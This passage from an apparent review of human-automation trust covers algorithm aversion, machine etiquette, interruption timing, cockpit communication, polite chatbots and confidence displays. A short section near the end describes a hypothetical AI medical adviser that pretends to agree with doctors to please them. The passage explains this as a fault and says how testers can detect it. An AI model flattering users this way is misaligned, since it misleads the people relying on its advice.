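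Operators may treat the weak signal as permission to do nothing. In the example, they would then miss 19 more events, a worse result than the strict threshold gives. Graded alarms therefore suit work in which operators have a separate, low-effort response to a weak warning. TCAS works roughly like this. It first alerts the crew to nearby traffic so that they can look for it, and tells them to manoeuvre only if the threat develops.

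### Good advice that people underuse

People also underuse aids that are nearly always right. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The two better aids improved performance, but earlier studies had found that people with such help fell well short of what they could have achieved. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people combined the aid's advice with their own judgement less efficiently than pairs of human partners do, even though the aid displayed a level of certainty.

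One explanation for under-reliance is algorithm aversion, a term from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, often their own. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They had also seen it make mistakes, which they seem to have forgiven less readily than a person's.

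The aversion has limits. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that ordinary people changed their estimates more when they thought advice came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgement, and national security experts discounted the algorithm's advice, which made them less accurate. In later work, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Confidence in one's own judgement and the experience of seeing the machine err seem to matter more than a general dislike of machines.

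Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The predictions did not improve accuracy on average. The radiologists gave them too little weight compared with their own reading, and treated the two as independent evidence even though both came largely from the same image.

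Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The program's finding is eight times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one. If it is independent evidence, the odds become 2 to 1, and the chance rises to 67%. A radiologist who gives the finding half its proper weight, multiplying the odds by the square root of eight, reaches only 41% and might send the patient home. But if the program is mostly responding to the same shadow that the radiologist has already noticed, its finding might only double the odds. The correct estimate would then be 33% rather than 67%.

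The two errors can therefore have opposite effects, which helps reconcile these results with the mammography experiment in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions. A doctor may give software too little weight on average but too much when it is wrong, so urging doctors to trust it more, or less, would improve some decisions and worsen others.

A 2025 follow-up by Agarwal, Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found the same under-use among people checking facts online, caused more by overconfidence in their own judgement than by doubts about the AI. People also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in that experiment was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the rest, along with its prediction. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases. The stakes are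 higher in medicine, where a confident error can kill, so a hospital would have to know how often the software is confidently wrong before letting it decide any cases.

The Swedish screening trial divided the work more cautiously. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the software helped determine whether a second would read it too.

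## What etiquette means for a machine

Designers of cockpits and control rooms also have to decide what the machine should report at once and what can wait, because people's attention is limited. Operators get used to this pattern of reporting and read meaning into any departure from it.

Etiquette, in Parasuraman and Miller's sense, is the set of rules behind these expectations. It includes courtesy, but also rules about when to alert people, whom to interrupt and what to repeat. Airliners hold back minor alerts during take-off, when the pilots have no attention to spare. A hospital monitor may page the patient's own nurse before it sounds an alarm for the whole ward. The system that warns pilots of approaching ground repeats "pull up" until the danger has passed, though such repetition would be rude in ordinary conversation.

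### Assistants that showed off

The idea of machine etiquette began as a complaint about adaptive user interfaces (AUIs). In *Rules of Etiquette, or How a Mannerly AUI should Comport Itself*, Miller (2000) warned a symposium on AUIs that these systems risked becoming social boors, and alluded to a paper clip that most of his readers loathed. He later compared them to small children who interrupt a conversation to show what they can do, and carry on long after anyone is interested. He included his own work in the criticism, since pilots had found early versions of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an experimental aid for helicopter crews, far too ready to help.

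His ten rules for a well-behaved interface were partly practical. The interface should make many correct moves for every error, be very easy to override, and never make the same mistake twice. It should not tell users what they already know, or do something merely because it can. He drew on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which speakers should be truthful, relevant and clear, and give as much information as the purpose needs and no more. He also borrowed from the Pilot's Associate, an earlier US Air Force project, whose designers had agreed that the pilot is always in charge and that controlling the aid must take less effort than the aid saves.

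The rules can conflict. One is to send the same information through several channels, while another is to avoid repetition. Miller offered the list as a starting point for argument, and it works better as a set of questions for designers than as a specification.

The helicopter project shows what Miller meant by etiquette without politeness. Pilots in two-person crews spent nearly a third of their time telling each other what they were doing and planning. The designers added a small display that showed which task the aid had inferred the crew was doing, and a button that let the pilots correct the inference. Miller reports that this seems to have improved performance, and acceptance even more. But pilots would find it useful to be able to correct the computer's mistakes even if they never thought of it as having etiquette.

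To support the idea that people apply social expectations to machines, Miller drew on the work of Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who showed that people often treat computers much as they treat each other. In one experiment, a computer tutored people, tested them and praised its own performance. People then rated it more favourably if they answered on that computer than if they answered on another one or on paper. They were experienced computer users and denied having been polite. A follow-up with a text-only computer produced the same pattern.

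That is good evidence that people follow a social rule towards a computer, but it doesn't show that a rude engine monitor will make them fly worse. Nass also described a telephone system that worked less well when it blamed callers for its own failures to understand them, which is slightly closer to showing that rudeness harms performance. By 2010 the subject filled a book of about 400 pages, *Human-Computer Etiquette* (Hayes and Miller, 2010).

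### The weight of a request

To predict which messages will seem rude, Miller turned to the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. Their theory of politeness starts from "face", the wish to direct one's own attention and actions and to have one's goals valued. Even a harmless remark threatens face slightly, as Miller and Ott, in *Politeness and Etiquette Modeling*, explain, because the hearer has to stop and attend to it. The size of the threat is:

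$$W = D + P + R$$

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition. Polite wording, which the theory calls redress, offsets W. Asking a stranger for money therefore takes more redress than asking a brother for the salt.

In *A Computational Approach to Etiquette*, Miller, Wu and Funk (2008) turned the theory into a program that scores polite and impolite behaviour and recommends what to do. A patent, *Systems and methods for determining social regard scores*, describes a similar system, with a database that stores a score for each kind of redress. In a simplified version, the scores for one message add up to V, and V − W estimates how the message will come across. A clearly negative result means the message is rude, and a clearly positive one means it is more deferential than the occasion requires.

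Suppose an ice detector in a cruising airliner has found icing conditions some way ahead, and the captain should turn on the engine anti-ice. With invented numbers, let D be 1 (the captain knows the system well), P be 4 (the captain can overrule it) and R be 2 (the job takes a moment), so W is 7. For the polite wording that offsets W, let a reason score 4, "suggest" 3, an apology 3, "may" 2, "perhaps think about" 4 and "when you have a moment" 3.

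| Wording | V | V − W | Predicted impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Engine anti-ice on." | 0 | −7 | Too blunt |
| "Icing ahead. Suggest engine anti-ice." | 7 | 0 | Suitable |
| "Sorry to interrupt. There may be ice ahead, so perhaps think about anti-ice when you have a moment." | 16 | +9 | Too soft |

The third message has a worse fault than its score suggests. It uses "may" to protect the captain's feelings, so the captain cannot tell whether the detector is uncertain or the designer was being polite. The second message gets most of its points for giving a reason, which the captain would want anyway.

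Adding up scores is also crude, since the effect of a word like "please" depends on where it comes in the sentence and what surrounds it. *Toward a Performative Understanding of Politeness* (Rudick and McGeough, 2019) reviews deeper objections from communication scholars to the theory's treatment of speakers' intentions, its use of Grice's assumption that speakers cooperate, and its notion of face. The objection about intentions matters most here because an ice detector has no intentions, so the formula can at best predict how a pilot will take the message.

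### Four ways to interrupt

A well-worded message can still arrive at a bad moment. In *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design*, McFarlane and Latorella (2002) distinguish four ways to deliver an interruption. They imagine someone supervising a robotic driver while talking to a passenger.

| Delivery | What happens when the robot needs attention | Main cost to a busy operator |
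|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The robot breaks into the conversation and insists on an answer. | The operator may lose the thread of the first task. |
| Negotiated | The robot signals, and the supervisor decides when to respond. | The operator has to make an extra decision and may put it off too long. |
| Mediated | A personal digital assistant decides when to let the robot through. | The operator now has the assistant to supervise as well. |
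| Scheduled | The robot may interrupt only at set times, such as every 15 minutes. | News goes stale while it waits. |

The harm from delivering a message immediately appears when the operator returns to the interrupted task. McFarlane and Latorella describe Latorella's experiment, in which airline pilots flew approaches in a simulator resembling a Boeing 747. When an instruction from air traffic control interrupted a procedure, the pilots were about 53% more likely to make errors in that procedure. Sometimes they forgot to tune the radio to the tower.

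*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) cites the crash of a Northwest Airlines flight after takeoff from Detroit. A controller had called with new taxiing instructions while the crew were in the middle of their checklist. They did not go back to the checklist and took off with the flaps wrongly set.

McFarlane then tested all four methods on 36 people, most of them students. They played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch figures jumping from a building. In each 4.5-minute trial, 80 small matching puzzles also arrived, and each one covered the game while the figures kept falling. Depending on the method, the puzzles appeared immediately, when the player chose, when few figures were in the air, or every 25 seconds. People did best overall when they chose when to see the puzzles. Immediate delivery was better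 only where small delays in answering a puzzle mattered.

Choosing the moment may not fully explain why players who controlled the timing did better. They could also return to the game with puzzles still waiting, whereas everyone else had to clear the queue first, which meant about seven puzzles in a row on the 25-second schedule. The mediator was also crude. It judged how busy players were by counting figures on the screen, so the experiment can't show what a better one would achieve.

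Letting people negotiate an interruption can also disturb them. In a telephone study that McFarlane and Latorella describe, callers could hear who else was trying to reach them either automatically, during a break of about a second in the conversation, or by pressing a button after a beep. Three times as many preferred the automatic version as preferred the button, because having to decide disturbed them more than the interruption did.

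A scheduled message about a random event waits half the interval on average, which is seven and a half minutes for the robot. That delay is fine for a maintenance reminder but makes a warning about a pedestrian useless. Mediation promises the most, because a perfect mediator would always detect when the operator could spare a moment, but designers have struggled to infer what operators are trying to do, even in the narrow setting of a fighter cockpit. Other experiments suggest a modest compromise, which is to deliver non-urgent messages between tasks.

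### What silence tells a colleague

Parasuraman and Miller explained the officers' confidence on the Royal Majesty by noting that people infer something even from a machine's silence. By Grice's maxim about giving enough information, a cooperative speaker who knew of a failure would have mentioned it, so a listener takes silence to mean that nothing has changed.

The more reliably a colleague or machine reports problems, the more strongly their silence suggests that nothing is wrong. Suppose an instrument fails on one flight in 1,000. If a colleague would report 99% of failures, her silence cuts the chance of a failure to about one in 100,000. If a machine's alert would reach the crew only 10% of the time, its silence leaves the chance at about one in 1,100. A crew who trusted the machine's silence as much as the colleague's would underestimate the chance of a failure by a factor of 90.

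The aircraft at Detroit had a system that should have warned the crew about the flaps, but the NTSB found that the system had no electrical power. Silence normally meant that the aircraft was ready to take off, but without power the system would have been silent whether or not the flaps were set.

A designer can make silence more informative by having the machine confirm at intervals that it is working, so that a missing confirmation becomes a warning. These confirmations break Miller's rule against repetition, and operators may soon stop noticing them. The designer has to decide whether uninformative silence or repetition is the less harmful breach of etiquette.

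### When courtesy hides danger

Politeness can hinder communication in a cockpit. Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986), in *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, analysed cockpit recordings from eight accidents for NASA and classified 1,725 utterances. They scored how indirect or tentative each one was, which linguists call mitigation. Subordinates softened their speech more than their superiors did. Softening was also a factor when crew members failed to get a new topic discussed or a suggestion accepted by the captain.

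One of the recordings comes from a United Airlines flight that circled near Portland in 1978 while the crew dealt with a landing-gear problem. The captain asked for weight figures based on another fifteen minutes in the air. The flight engineer replied, "Fifteen minutes is gonna really run us low on fuel here." The remark is clear in hindsight, but the engineer phrased it as an observation about fuel and left the captain to conclude that he should land. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed.

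Fischer and Orasanu (1999) cite accident analyses showing that junior crew members often failed to get a senior colleague's attention or change their decision. After a NASA workshop in 1979, airlines began training juniors to be more assertive and captains to be less overbearing. It would make little sense to build machines that give the same deferential, softened warnings that airlines have spent decades training people not to give.

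Courtesy about timing is just as dangerous. McFarlane's mediator held puzzles back when the player was busy. An operator is busiest in an emergency, so a machine that followed the same rule would be most likely to withhold a message when the operator most needed it.

The recordings don't prove that soft speech causes accidents, because all eight flights ended badly and nobody transcribes the flights on which a tentative remark was enough. People also soften suggestions they are unsure of, and a captain may be right to reject more of those. A larger study suggests that much of the blame lies with the listener. According to a summary by Psych Safety, Noort, Reader and Gillespie examined recordings from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018 and found that someone had voiced a safety concern in all but two. People listened less to junior crew than to senior crew, and juniors raised fewer concerns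 after people listened poorly.

A machine has no career to protect, and it will give its tenth warning as easily as its first. But it can't make anyone listen, and plainer wording may not help if the operator has already decided its messages don't matter.

### Is bluntness good manners?

Defenders of etiquette reply that bluntness is good manners in an emergency. Goguen and colleagues' findings fit this view, since everyone softened their speech less once the crew had recognised a problem or an emergency. But the worst moment comes earlier, when only one person has seen the danger and may still be speaking as politely as on an ordinary flight. A machine that detects a fault before the operator does is in the same position, so its designer has to base its tone on what it has detected rather than on how calm the operator seems.

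The icing example shows a weakness in this reply. Suppose ice is already choking the engines. Brown and Levinson's formula has no term for urgency, and the captain's power and distance still add up to 5, so the formula calls for some softening. To justify "Engine anti-ice on", someone has to set R at −5. That seems reasonable, since the warning does the captain a favour, but anyone who picks R after seeing how the captain reacted can make the formula fit any wording. Miller loosened the idea further by allowing that a deliberate breach of etiquette is sometimes highly useful.

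Etiquette is too flexible to refute as a general account of how operators understand machines, because a blunt warning can be called good manners for the situation if it works and rude if it fails. The version that scores situations and wordings can be refuted if researchers set the scores before the test. One group of pilots could rate the situations and the wordings, and a second group, who never saw the ratings, could fly with the messages.

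Varying rank would be a sharper test, because rank is part of the formula but is unrelated to how visible or loud a message is. Experimenters could give pilots a blunt or a softened version of the same advice, equally long and equally noticeable. They could tell half the pilots that they may reject the system's advice, and the other half that they must follow it, as they must with TCAS. The formula predicts that softening should improve the response to the system that only advises, but should help much less, or even do harm, when the system has the authority to command. Greater obedience to the commanding system would prove little by itself, since pilots would presumably obey it more anyway.

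## Experiments on machine etiquette

In a 2004 experiment, Parasuraman and Miller tested the timing and repetition of a machine's messages, using wording that was never especially polite or rude. They wanted a form of etiquette that even a machine with only a text display could have, so they varied whether the machine interrupted people and whether it hurried them. They expected manners to affect trust because, as Lee and See had argued, operators who cannot follow how a complex machine works judge it by the category they place it in and how they feel about it.

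### The 2004 experiment

Sixteen people took part, some of them general aviation pilots and the rest non-pilots. They worked on a desktop flight simulation, steering with a joystick and managing fuel by hand, which kept them busy. Their third task was to diagnose engine faults with the help of a program. When the program detected a possible fault, it displayed a message naming the readings to check and the likely problem, such as a flame-out in engine 1.

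In the good-etiquette condition, the program gave five seconds' warning before its advice. It stayed silent if the participant was already looking up the reading, and it suggested the next check only after the current one was finished. In the bad-etiquette condition, the program gave advice without warning, even when participants were already following it, and urged the next check too early. The advice was right for 8 faults in 10 in the high-reliability condition and 6 in 10 in the low-reliability condition.

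People diagnosed more faults correctly when the advice was more reliable (p < 0.01), and also when the program had good manners (p < 0.05). Trust ratings followed the same pattern. The best results came from reliable advice delivered patiently. People did almost as well with a patient program that was right 60% of the time as with an impatient one that was right 80% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant.

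Participants noticed the difference in manners. One "hated it when it kept interrupting me", while another praised the patient version for not being intrusive.

Any interruption, rude or not, might have had this effect, so Parasuraman and Miller ran a control group of four more people. They received general reminders to keep flying well without forgetting the engines. The reminders came either without warning at any time, or with a warning and never during a diagnosis. Reliability still affected diagnosis and trust, but the intrusiveness of the reminders did not. Parasuraman and Miller concluded that the harm in the main experiment came from nagging people about things they were already doing.

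### How much the result can support

With sixteen people, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. If half of them had used each version, the difference would have had to be at least about one and a half standard deviations. Small studies that find a significant effect also tend to exaggerate its size. The lack of a significant difference between the two mixed conditions does not show that they were equal, because a sample this small could easily miss a real difference.

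The control group has the same weakness. The effect of reliability was large enough to detect among four people, but a moderate effect of interruption might have gone undetected. The reminders also contained no specific request, so a busy person could ignore them. A message that names two gauges takes time to read and compare with the check already under way. Detailed messages at bad moments may therefore disrupt a diagnosis whether or not anyone finds them rude.

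Every part of the program's good manners would have helped even someone who had never thought of machines as having manners. A warning lets people reach a stopping point, and leaving out redundant messages gives them less to read. Few pilots would call a routine instruction from air traffic control rude, but the airline pilots in Latorella's experiment made more errors in a procedure after one interrupted it.

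It is harder to judge whether the rise in trust was justified. A program that is right 60% of the time does not become more accurate by not interrupting, so if its patience raised people's estimates of its accuracy, it harmed their calibration. But trust also concerns how much the machine will help, and the patient program did help more, so some increase was justified.

Parasuraman and Miller give only an overall success rate for each condition, but settling the matter would require knowing what people did when the advice was wrong. Suppose people using the impatient program whose advice was right 60% of the time diagnosed 80% of faults when the advice was right and 40% when it was wrong, or 64% overall. If patience made them readier to accept any advice, those rates might become 95% and 35%. The overall rate would rise to 71%, yet people would be worse at resisting wrong advice. That could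 be a bad trade in an aircraft, where shutting down the wrong engine may do far more harm than a slow diagnosis.

Parasuraman and Miller anticipated the objection that designers might use good manners to cover for poor automation. They replied that people performed best when the program was both reliable and polite. That is a good reason to build programs with both qualities, but it does not protect operators whose program is polite but unreliable.

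### Rude feedback at Clemson

Guyton's (2021) master's thesis at Clemson University, *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, tested etiquette on a much larger group and analyzed data from 204 students, who took part online from home. About half played a taxi dispatcher with ten seconds to match the closest taxi and customer on a map. The others did the same task with higher imagined stakes, as a battlefield commander matching friendly and enemy units.

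An automated assistant gave the students a list of possible pairs. The list was in random order in half the blocks of trials and ranked from best to worst in the other half. The assistant's calculations were right 80% or 60% of the time.

Politeness varied only in the feedback given after each answer. Polite feedback praised correct answers and apologised for wrong ones, for example "I'm sorry, that's incorrect, you will get the next one". Rude feedback merely confirmed correct answers and blamed students for errors with messages such as "you are wrong, you cost the company the fare", accompanied by the colour red and exclamation marks.

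| | Polite feedback | Rude feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the taxi task | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy in the battlefield task | 65.6% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy with the ranked list, both tasks | 71.1% | 73.6% |
| Self-confidence without the aid (10–100) | 66.7 | 62.8 |
| Reported reliance on the ranked list (10–100) | 53.0 | 59.8 |

Guyton predicted that politeness would improve performance. It made no difference in the battlefield task, and students in the taxi task did better with rude feedback. The effect was small. Tone explained about 2% of the variation in taxi accuracy, and the difference was roughly 0.29 standard deviations. Tone explained about 1% of the variation in accuracy with the ranked list.

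Even these small effects are less certain than they appear in the thesis. Its tests have about 820 degrees of freedom, so they seem to treat each student's four blocks as coming from four different people. The published p-value for the taxi task (below 0.01) would be correct if each student's results were unrelated across blocks, but it would be about 0.17 if each student scored the same in every block. The correct value is somewhere in between, so the study is better evidence against a large benefit from polite feedback than for a benefit from rudeness.

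Total trust did not differ either. Of the four trust questions, only the one about students' confidence that they could do the task without the aid showed a significant overall difference, with tone explaining 0.8% of the variation. This question measures students' trust in themselves, although Guyton counts the polite group's higher rating as greater trust in the automation. In John Lee's milk plant experiments, greater self-confidence was a reason to use automation less.

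The other ratings fit that pattern. Students who received rude feedback were less sure of themselves and said they relied more on the ranked list. The later article by Guyton, Pak and Rovira, *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance*, similarly reports that rudeness increased reliance and automation bias, which improved performance when the aid was most capable, but also added to students' workload and lowered their self-confidence.

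If that account is right, the benefit of rudeness depends on the quality of the aid. A student who always took the top-ranked suggestion would have averaged about 70%, close to what both groups achieved. With a worse aid, the same increase in reliance would have lowered scores.

Students also rated the task as more important when the feedback was rude, and this effect was stronger in the taxi task. They may have needed a rebuke to take the taxi task seriously, but not the task involving soldiers, where the imagined stakes were higher. This could explain why rudeness improved accuracy only among the dispatchers. It would also suggest that rudeness is of little use in a real cockpit or control room, where the stakes are obvious.

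The Clemson study, often set against the 2004 experiment, was not a direct replication of it. Parasuraman and Miller varied when advice arrived and whether it repeated what people were already doing, while Guyton varied the tone of comments that arrived after the decision, when they could no longer interrupt it. The participants and tasks also differed, and Guyton's rude comments combined blame with a bright colour. Both results could be correct, because interrupting people may harm their diagnosis, while a sharp comment afterwards may do no harm and even make them try harder.

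### Politeness and obedience

Many cockpit messages are instructions about what to do next rather than feedback on past performance. Christopher Miller and his colleagues tested the wording of instructions like these. According to Guyton, their 2006 work found that rude automation reduced compliance and trust and increased perceived workload.

Compliance is a better measure than liking, but it is useful only when the instruction is right. If politeness made more people obey a false alarm, it would cause more harm. Experiments also need to measure obedience separately from attitudes, because people can resent an instruction and still follow it immediately, as pilots may do with a collision warning. SAGE Podcast's *Politeness in Teams* describes an experiment designed to measure both. The researchers tested college students and professional combat air controllers, varying how polite an instruction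 was and how close the person giving it was to the recipient. Including the controllers makes the experiment more relevant to high-criticality work than most, because following instructions is part of their job.

### Adapting to the person

Michael Dorneich and his colleagues studied machines that adapt their etiquette to the user's state. *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System* (2012) reports their tests of the Communications Scheduler, a wearable system for soldiers on foot. They modeled it on a good administrative assistant, who knows when to put a call through. The system used brain and heart sensors to estimate how busy the wearer was, and weighed that estimate against a message's priority to determine whether to deliver it.

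When the wearers were overloaded, holding messages back improved their performance on the main task but made them less aware of their other tasks. That loss matters because a soldier who is busy with one threat may need to hear about another. This is stronger evidence of a trade-off in timing than the 2004 experiment, because it shows a drawback of delaying messages as well as a benefit.

Dorneich also worked with Euijung Yang on manners in teaching. In *Evaluating Human–Automation Etiquette Strategies to Mitigate User Frustration and Improve Learning* (2018), 40 students each solved 20 hard mathematics problems from a graduate entrance exam. A computer tutor gave feedback in one of four styles drawn from Brown and Levinson: blunt, complimentary, apologetic about imposing, or indirect. It gave no feedback on some problems. The researchers frustrated students by setting time limits and labelling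 half the problems as easy when they were as hard as the rest.

Students' performance, motivation, confidence and satisfaction all changed with the style of feedback, and the most effective style depended on whether they were frustrated. In follow-up work, a tutor that used rules to choose its style did better on all four measures than one that changed style at random.

This is some of the better evidence that wording can affect performance as well as feelings, but a tutor has a different job from an engine monitor. The tutor is meant to keep a discouraged student working, and the student has several minutes to recover. An operator facing an engine fire doesn't need encouragement to care about it and has no time to interpret an indirect hint.

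### Faces, voices and polite cars

A face or a voice encourages people to judge a machine by human standards, so manners might matter more when a machine seems human. As one test of this idea, Zhu and Kaber (2012) applied politeness strategies to a hospital robot in a simulated medicine delivery in *Effects of etiquette strategy on human-robot interaction*. Brown and Levinson's model of politeness applied only partly to such robots, which suggests that designers cannot simply copy the wording a nurse would use.

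Other work on medicine delivery focused on how patients felt. Zhang, Kaber and colleagues (2010), in *Service robot feature design effects on user perceptions and emotional responses*, studied how a robot's interface affected older people's perceptions and emotions. Swangnetr, Zhu and colleagues, in *Assessing the Effects of Humanoid Robot Features on Patient Emotion*, examined combinations of human-like features, starting from earlier findings that a face does more than a voice or interactivity to produce positive emotions. Patients who like a robot may be more willing to accept it, but they cannot judge from an appealing face whether it has brought the right pills.

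Studies of cars and computer teammates report similar gains in trust. In *Polite speech strategies and their impact on drivers' trust in autonomous vehicles*, drivers found polite vehicles more sociable and trustworthy, and their instructions more acceptable. Politeness seemed to strengthen drivers' sense of a social presence in the car and thereby raise their trust. Giving reasons for requests and thanking drivers for cooperating seemed to work best. Unlike thanks, reasons can also improve a driver's decisions, because they contain information about the road.

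*Understanding the Impact and Design of AI Teammate Etiquette* compared AI teammates that followed traditional rules of machine etiquette with others that ignored them. People trusted the well-mannered teammates more and perceived both the AI and the team as performing better, but they did not all like the same behaviour.

### A polite chatbot that is sometimes wrong

Chatbots use human-like language even without a face, and they sometimes present false information in completely confident terms. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin tested whether politeness changes how often people accept such errors. Based on the Clemson result, they expected people to rely more on a less polite chatbot.

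The researchers gave students from Clemson and the US Military Academy at West Point 30 hard general-knowledge questions, each with four possible answers. 76 students had no help, 68 used a chatbot with a neutral tone and 52 used a polite one. The chatbot was a simulation, so the researchers could control its errors. It gave true information on 21 questions and false information on nine. The polite chatbot made the same basic claims but added phrases such as "with respect".

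| | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True answers accepted, of 21 | 19.2 | 18.6 |
| False answers accepted, of 9 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Final score | 68% | 69% |
| Trust in the AI (out of 10) | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Mental workload | 3.8 | 4.7 |

The first two rows show numbers of answers, calculated from the published shares of all 30 questions. Students with the polite chatbot accepted fewer false answers, but they also accepted slightly fewer true ones, so their final score was only a point higher. Both groups did far better than the students without help, who scored 39%. But a student who accepted everything the chatbot said would have scored 70%.

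Pak and colleagues also scored how well students told true answers from false ones, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The neutral group scored 0.79 and the polite group 0.80. These scores appear to have been calculated from shares of all 30 questions. Using shares of the 21 true and nine false answers instead gives roughly 0.64 and 0.73, so the students were probably worse at telling true from false than the published scores suggest, and politeness may have helped them more.

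Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so politeness seems to have worked in some other way. Pak and colleagues suggest that it made students pay closer attention, which would fit the students' higher mental workload. At Clemson, however, rude feedback increased workload, so extra effort alone cannot explain the results of both studies.

A simpler explanation is that the polite wording hinted at doubt. In the published example, the false answer credits Hearst Castle in California to an invented Italian architect. The polite version adds that his role "warrants polite further inquiry", which a careful reader could take as a sign that the claim is doubtful. The polite answers were also about 8 to 10 words longer on average. If other answers contained similar hints, expressed doubt may have caused some of the effect attributed to politeness. A better test would add courteous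 phrases unrelated to the evidence and vary expressions of doubt separately.

The quiz had no serious consequences, and students had no independent source to check. A doctor can check the machine's claim against a scan, and a pilot can check it against other instruments, so the size of the effect could be quite different in their work.

### Flattery as a fault in the advice

A chatbot can use warm wording without changing its conclusion. Flattery becomes more dangerous when the chatbot changes its conclusion to agree with the user. A doctor who asks for a second opinion learns less from agreement if the adviser tends to agree anyway.

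Suppose a doctor sees 100 cases, each with two possible diagnoses, and gets 80 right. An AI adviser is right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the doctor's. When they agree, the doctor has a 97% chance of being right. If the adviser pretends to agree in half of the cases where it disagrees, to please the doctor, the doctor's chance of being right when they seem to agree falls to 87%. The adviser also objects to only 9 of the doctor's 20 errors instead of 18.

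The flattering adviser would probably also get better ratings, since it disagrees half as often. Evaluators who asked doctors only whether they liked and trusted it could therefore rate the worse product higher. Testers can detect the problem by giving the adviser the same case twice, once with a wrong opinion from the user and once without, and checking whether its conclusion changes.

### Which manners improve performance

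Timing has the best evidence of a benefit in work that resembles high-criticality operation, and the benefit does not require operators to see the machine as polite. People diagnosed faults better when the machine waited for them to finish a step and left out advice they were already following. Overloaded soldiers did better at their main task when the system held messages back, but they were less aware of the wider situation, so a designer must still decide which messages can wait.

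The evidence on wording is mixed. The style of feedback affected how well students solved mathematics problems, and polite phrases may have helped others reject false answers. Yet rude feedback did not reduce accuracy in an experiment at Clemson and may have improved it slightly. Polite speech in cars and good manners in AI teammates raised trust, but the reported gains are a poor basis for claims about safety because they measure people's opinions of the machine.

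Better evidence on wording will need large experiments, with about 190 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in the taxi task. It is easy enough to recruit that many students online, but very hard to recruit that many airline pilots for a full simulator. Researchers who can recruit only a few dozen professionals would do better to study timing, where the effects may be large enough for them to detect.

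## Showing confidence, reasons and system state

A well-timed message must also contain information the operator can use. On the Royal Majesty, the officers needed to see the letters "DR", for dead reckoning. An officer who saw them on the central console and knew that dead reckoning ignores wind and current would have had a reason to check the ship's position by other means.

An operator deciding whether to rely on a machine in a given case needs to know its current mode, what it will do next, how likely it is to be right, and why it reached its answer. Researchers call a display transparent if it provides this information. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* outlines a common scheme with three levels. The first covers the machine's goals and proposed actions, the second its reasoning, and the third the likely outcome and how uncertain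 it is. The levels describe how much information a display contains, but a designer still has to work out which parts deserve a busy operator's attention.

### Averages and confidence scores

Average reliability helps an operator decide how much to check, but not which answers to check. Suppose a machine gives 1,000 answers and is right 99% of the time on 770 of them and 60% of the time on the other 230. It makes about 8 errors in the first group and 92 in the second, so it is right 90% of the time overall. The operator has time to check 230 answers, and checking a wrong answer always reveals the error. An operator who knows only the average has to pick answers at random and will find about 23 errors. If the machine attaches an accurate confidence score to each answer, the operator can check the 230 doubtful ones and find about 92 errors.

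A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the results, so that 99 of every 100 answers marked 99% are right. Suppose a machine gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and marks 770 answers 99% and 230 answers 60%, effectively at random. An operator who rechecks the answers marked 60% finds only 23 errors. The other 77 are among the answers marked 99%, where the operator expects about 8 errors and has little reason to look.

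A confidence score that is consistently too high does less harm, because the operator can still check the lowest-scoring answers first and may learn to discount the numbers. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) describes an experiment in which people given false reliability figures soon ignored them and relied on the results they saw. But operators of equipment that rarely fails see too few errors to learn this way.

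### Pilots in icing conditions

Ice can make an aircraft stall, and the right response depends on a correct diagnosis. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence.

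The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This last effect may be the most useful, since it lets a pilot who has already acted on bad advice recover.

The aid's confidence was unusually informative. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), its advice was right 89% of the time when confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. Some pilots said they always rejected low-confidence advice. If there were two possible responses, they would have been right 75% of the time by doing so. But if a score meant that the advice was right 60% of the time, pilots who rejected it would be right only 40% of the time, and those with no way to check it would do better to follow it. The experiment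 is therefore weaker evidence that showing confidence helps when scores signal only moderate doubt.

In an earlier icing experiment, Sarter and colleagues compared status displays, which describe the situation, with command displays, which tell the pilot what to do. Both displays helped when their information was accurate, but inaccurate information made pilots perform worse than they did without an aid, especially when it came as a command or the icing was unfamiliar. A command lets the pilot skip a step of reasoning in which they might have noticed the error.

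### What researchers had tried by 2023

The icing study is one of 96 papers that Wischnewski and colleagues selected from more than 1,000 for a review of attempts to calibrate trust.

| When the help came | What researchers tried | Examples of results |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Facts about what the system can and cannot do, and training | Drivers who knew a less capable car's limits had fewer accidents with it. |
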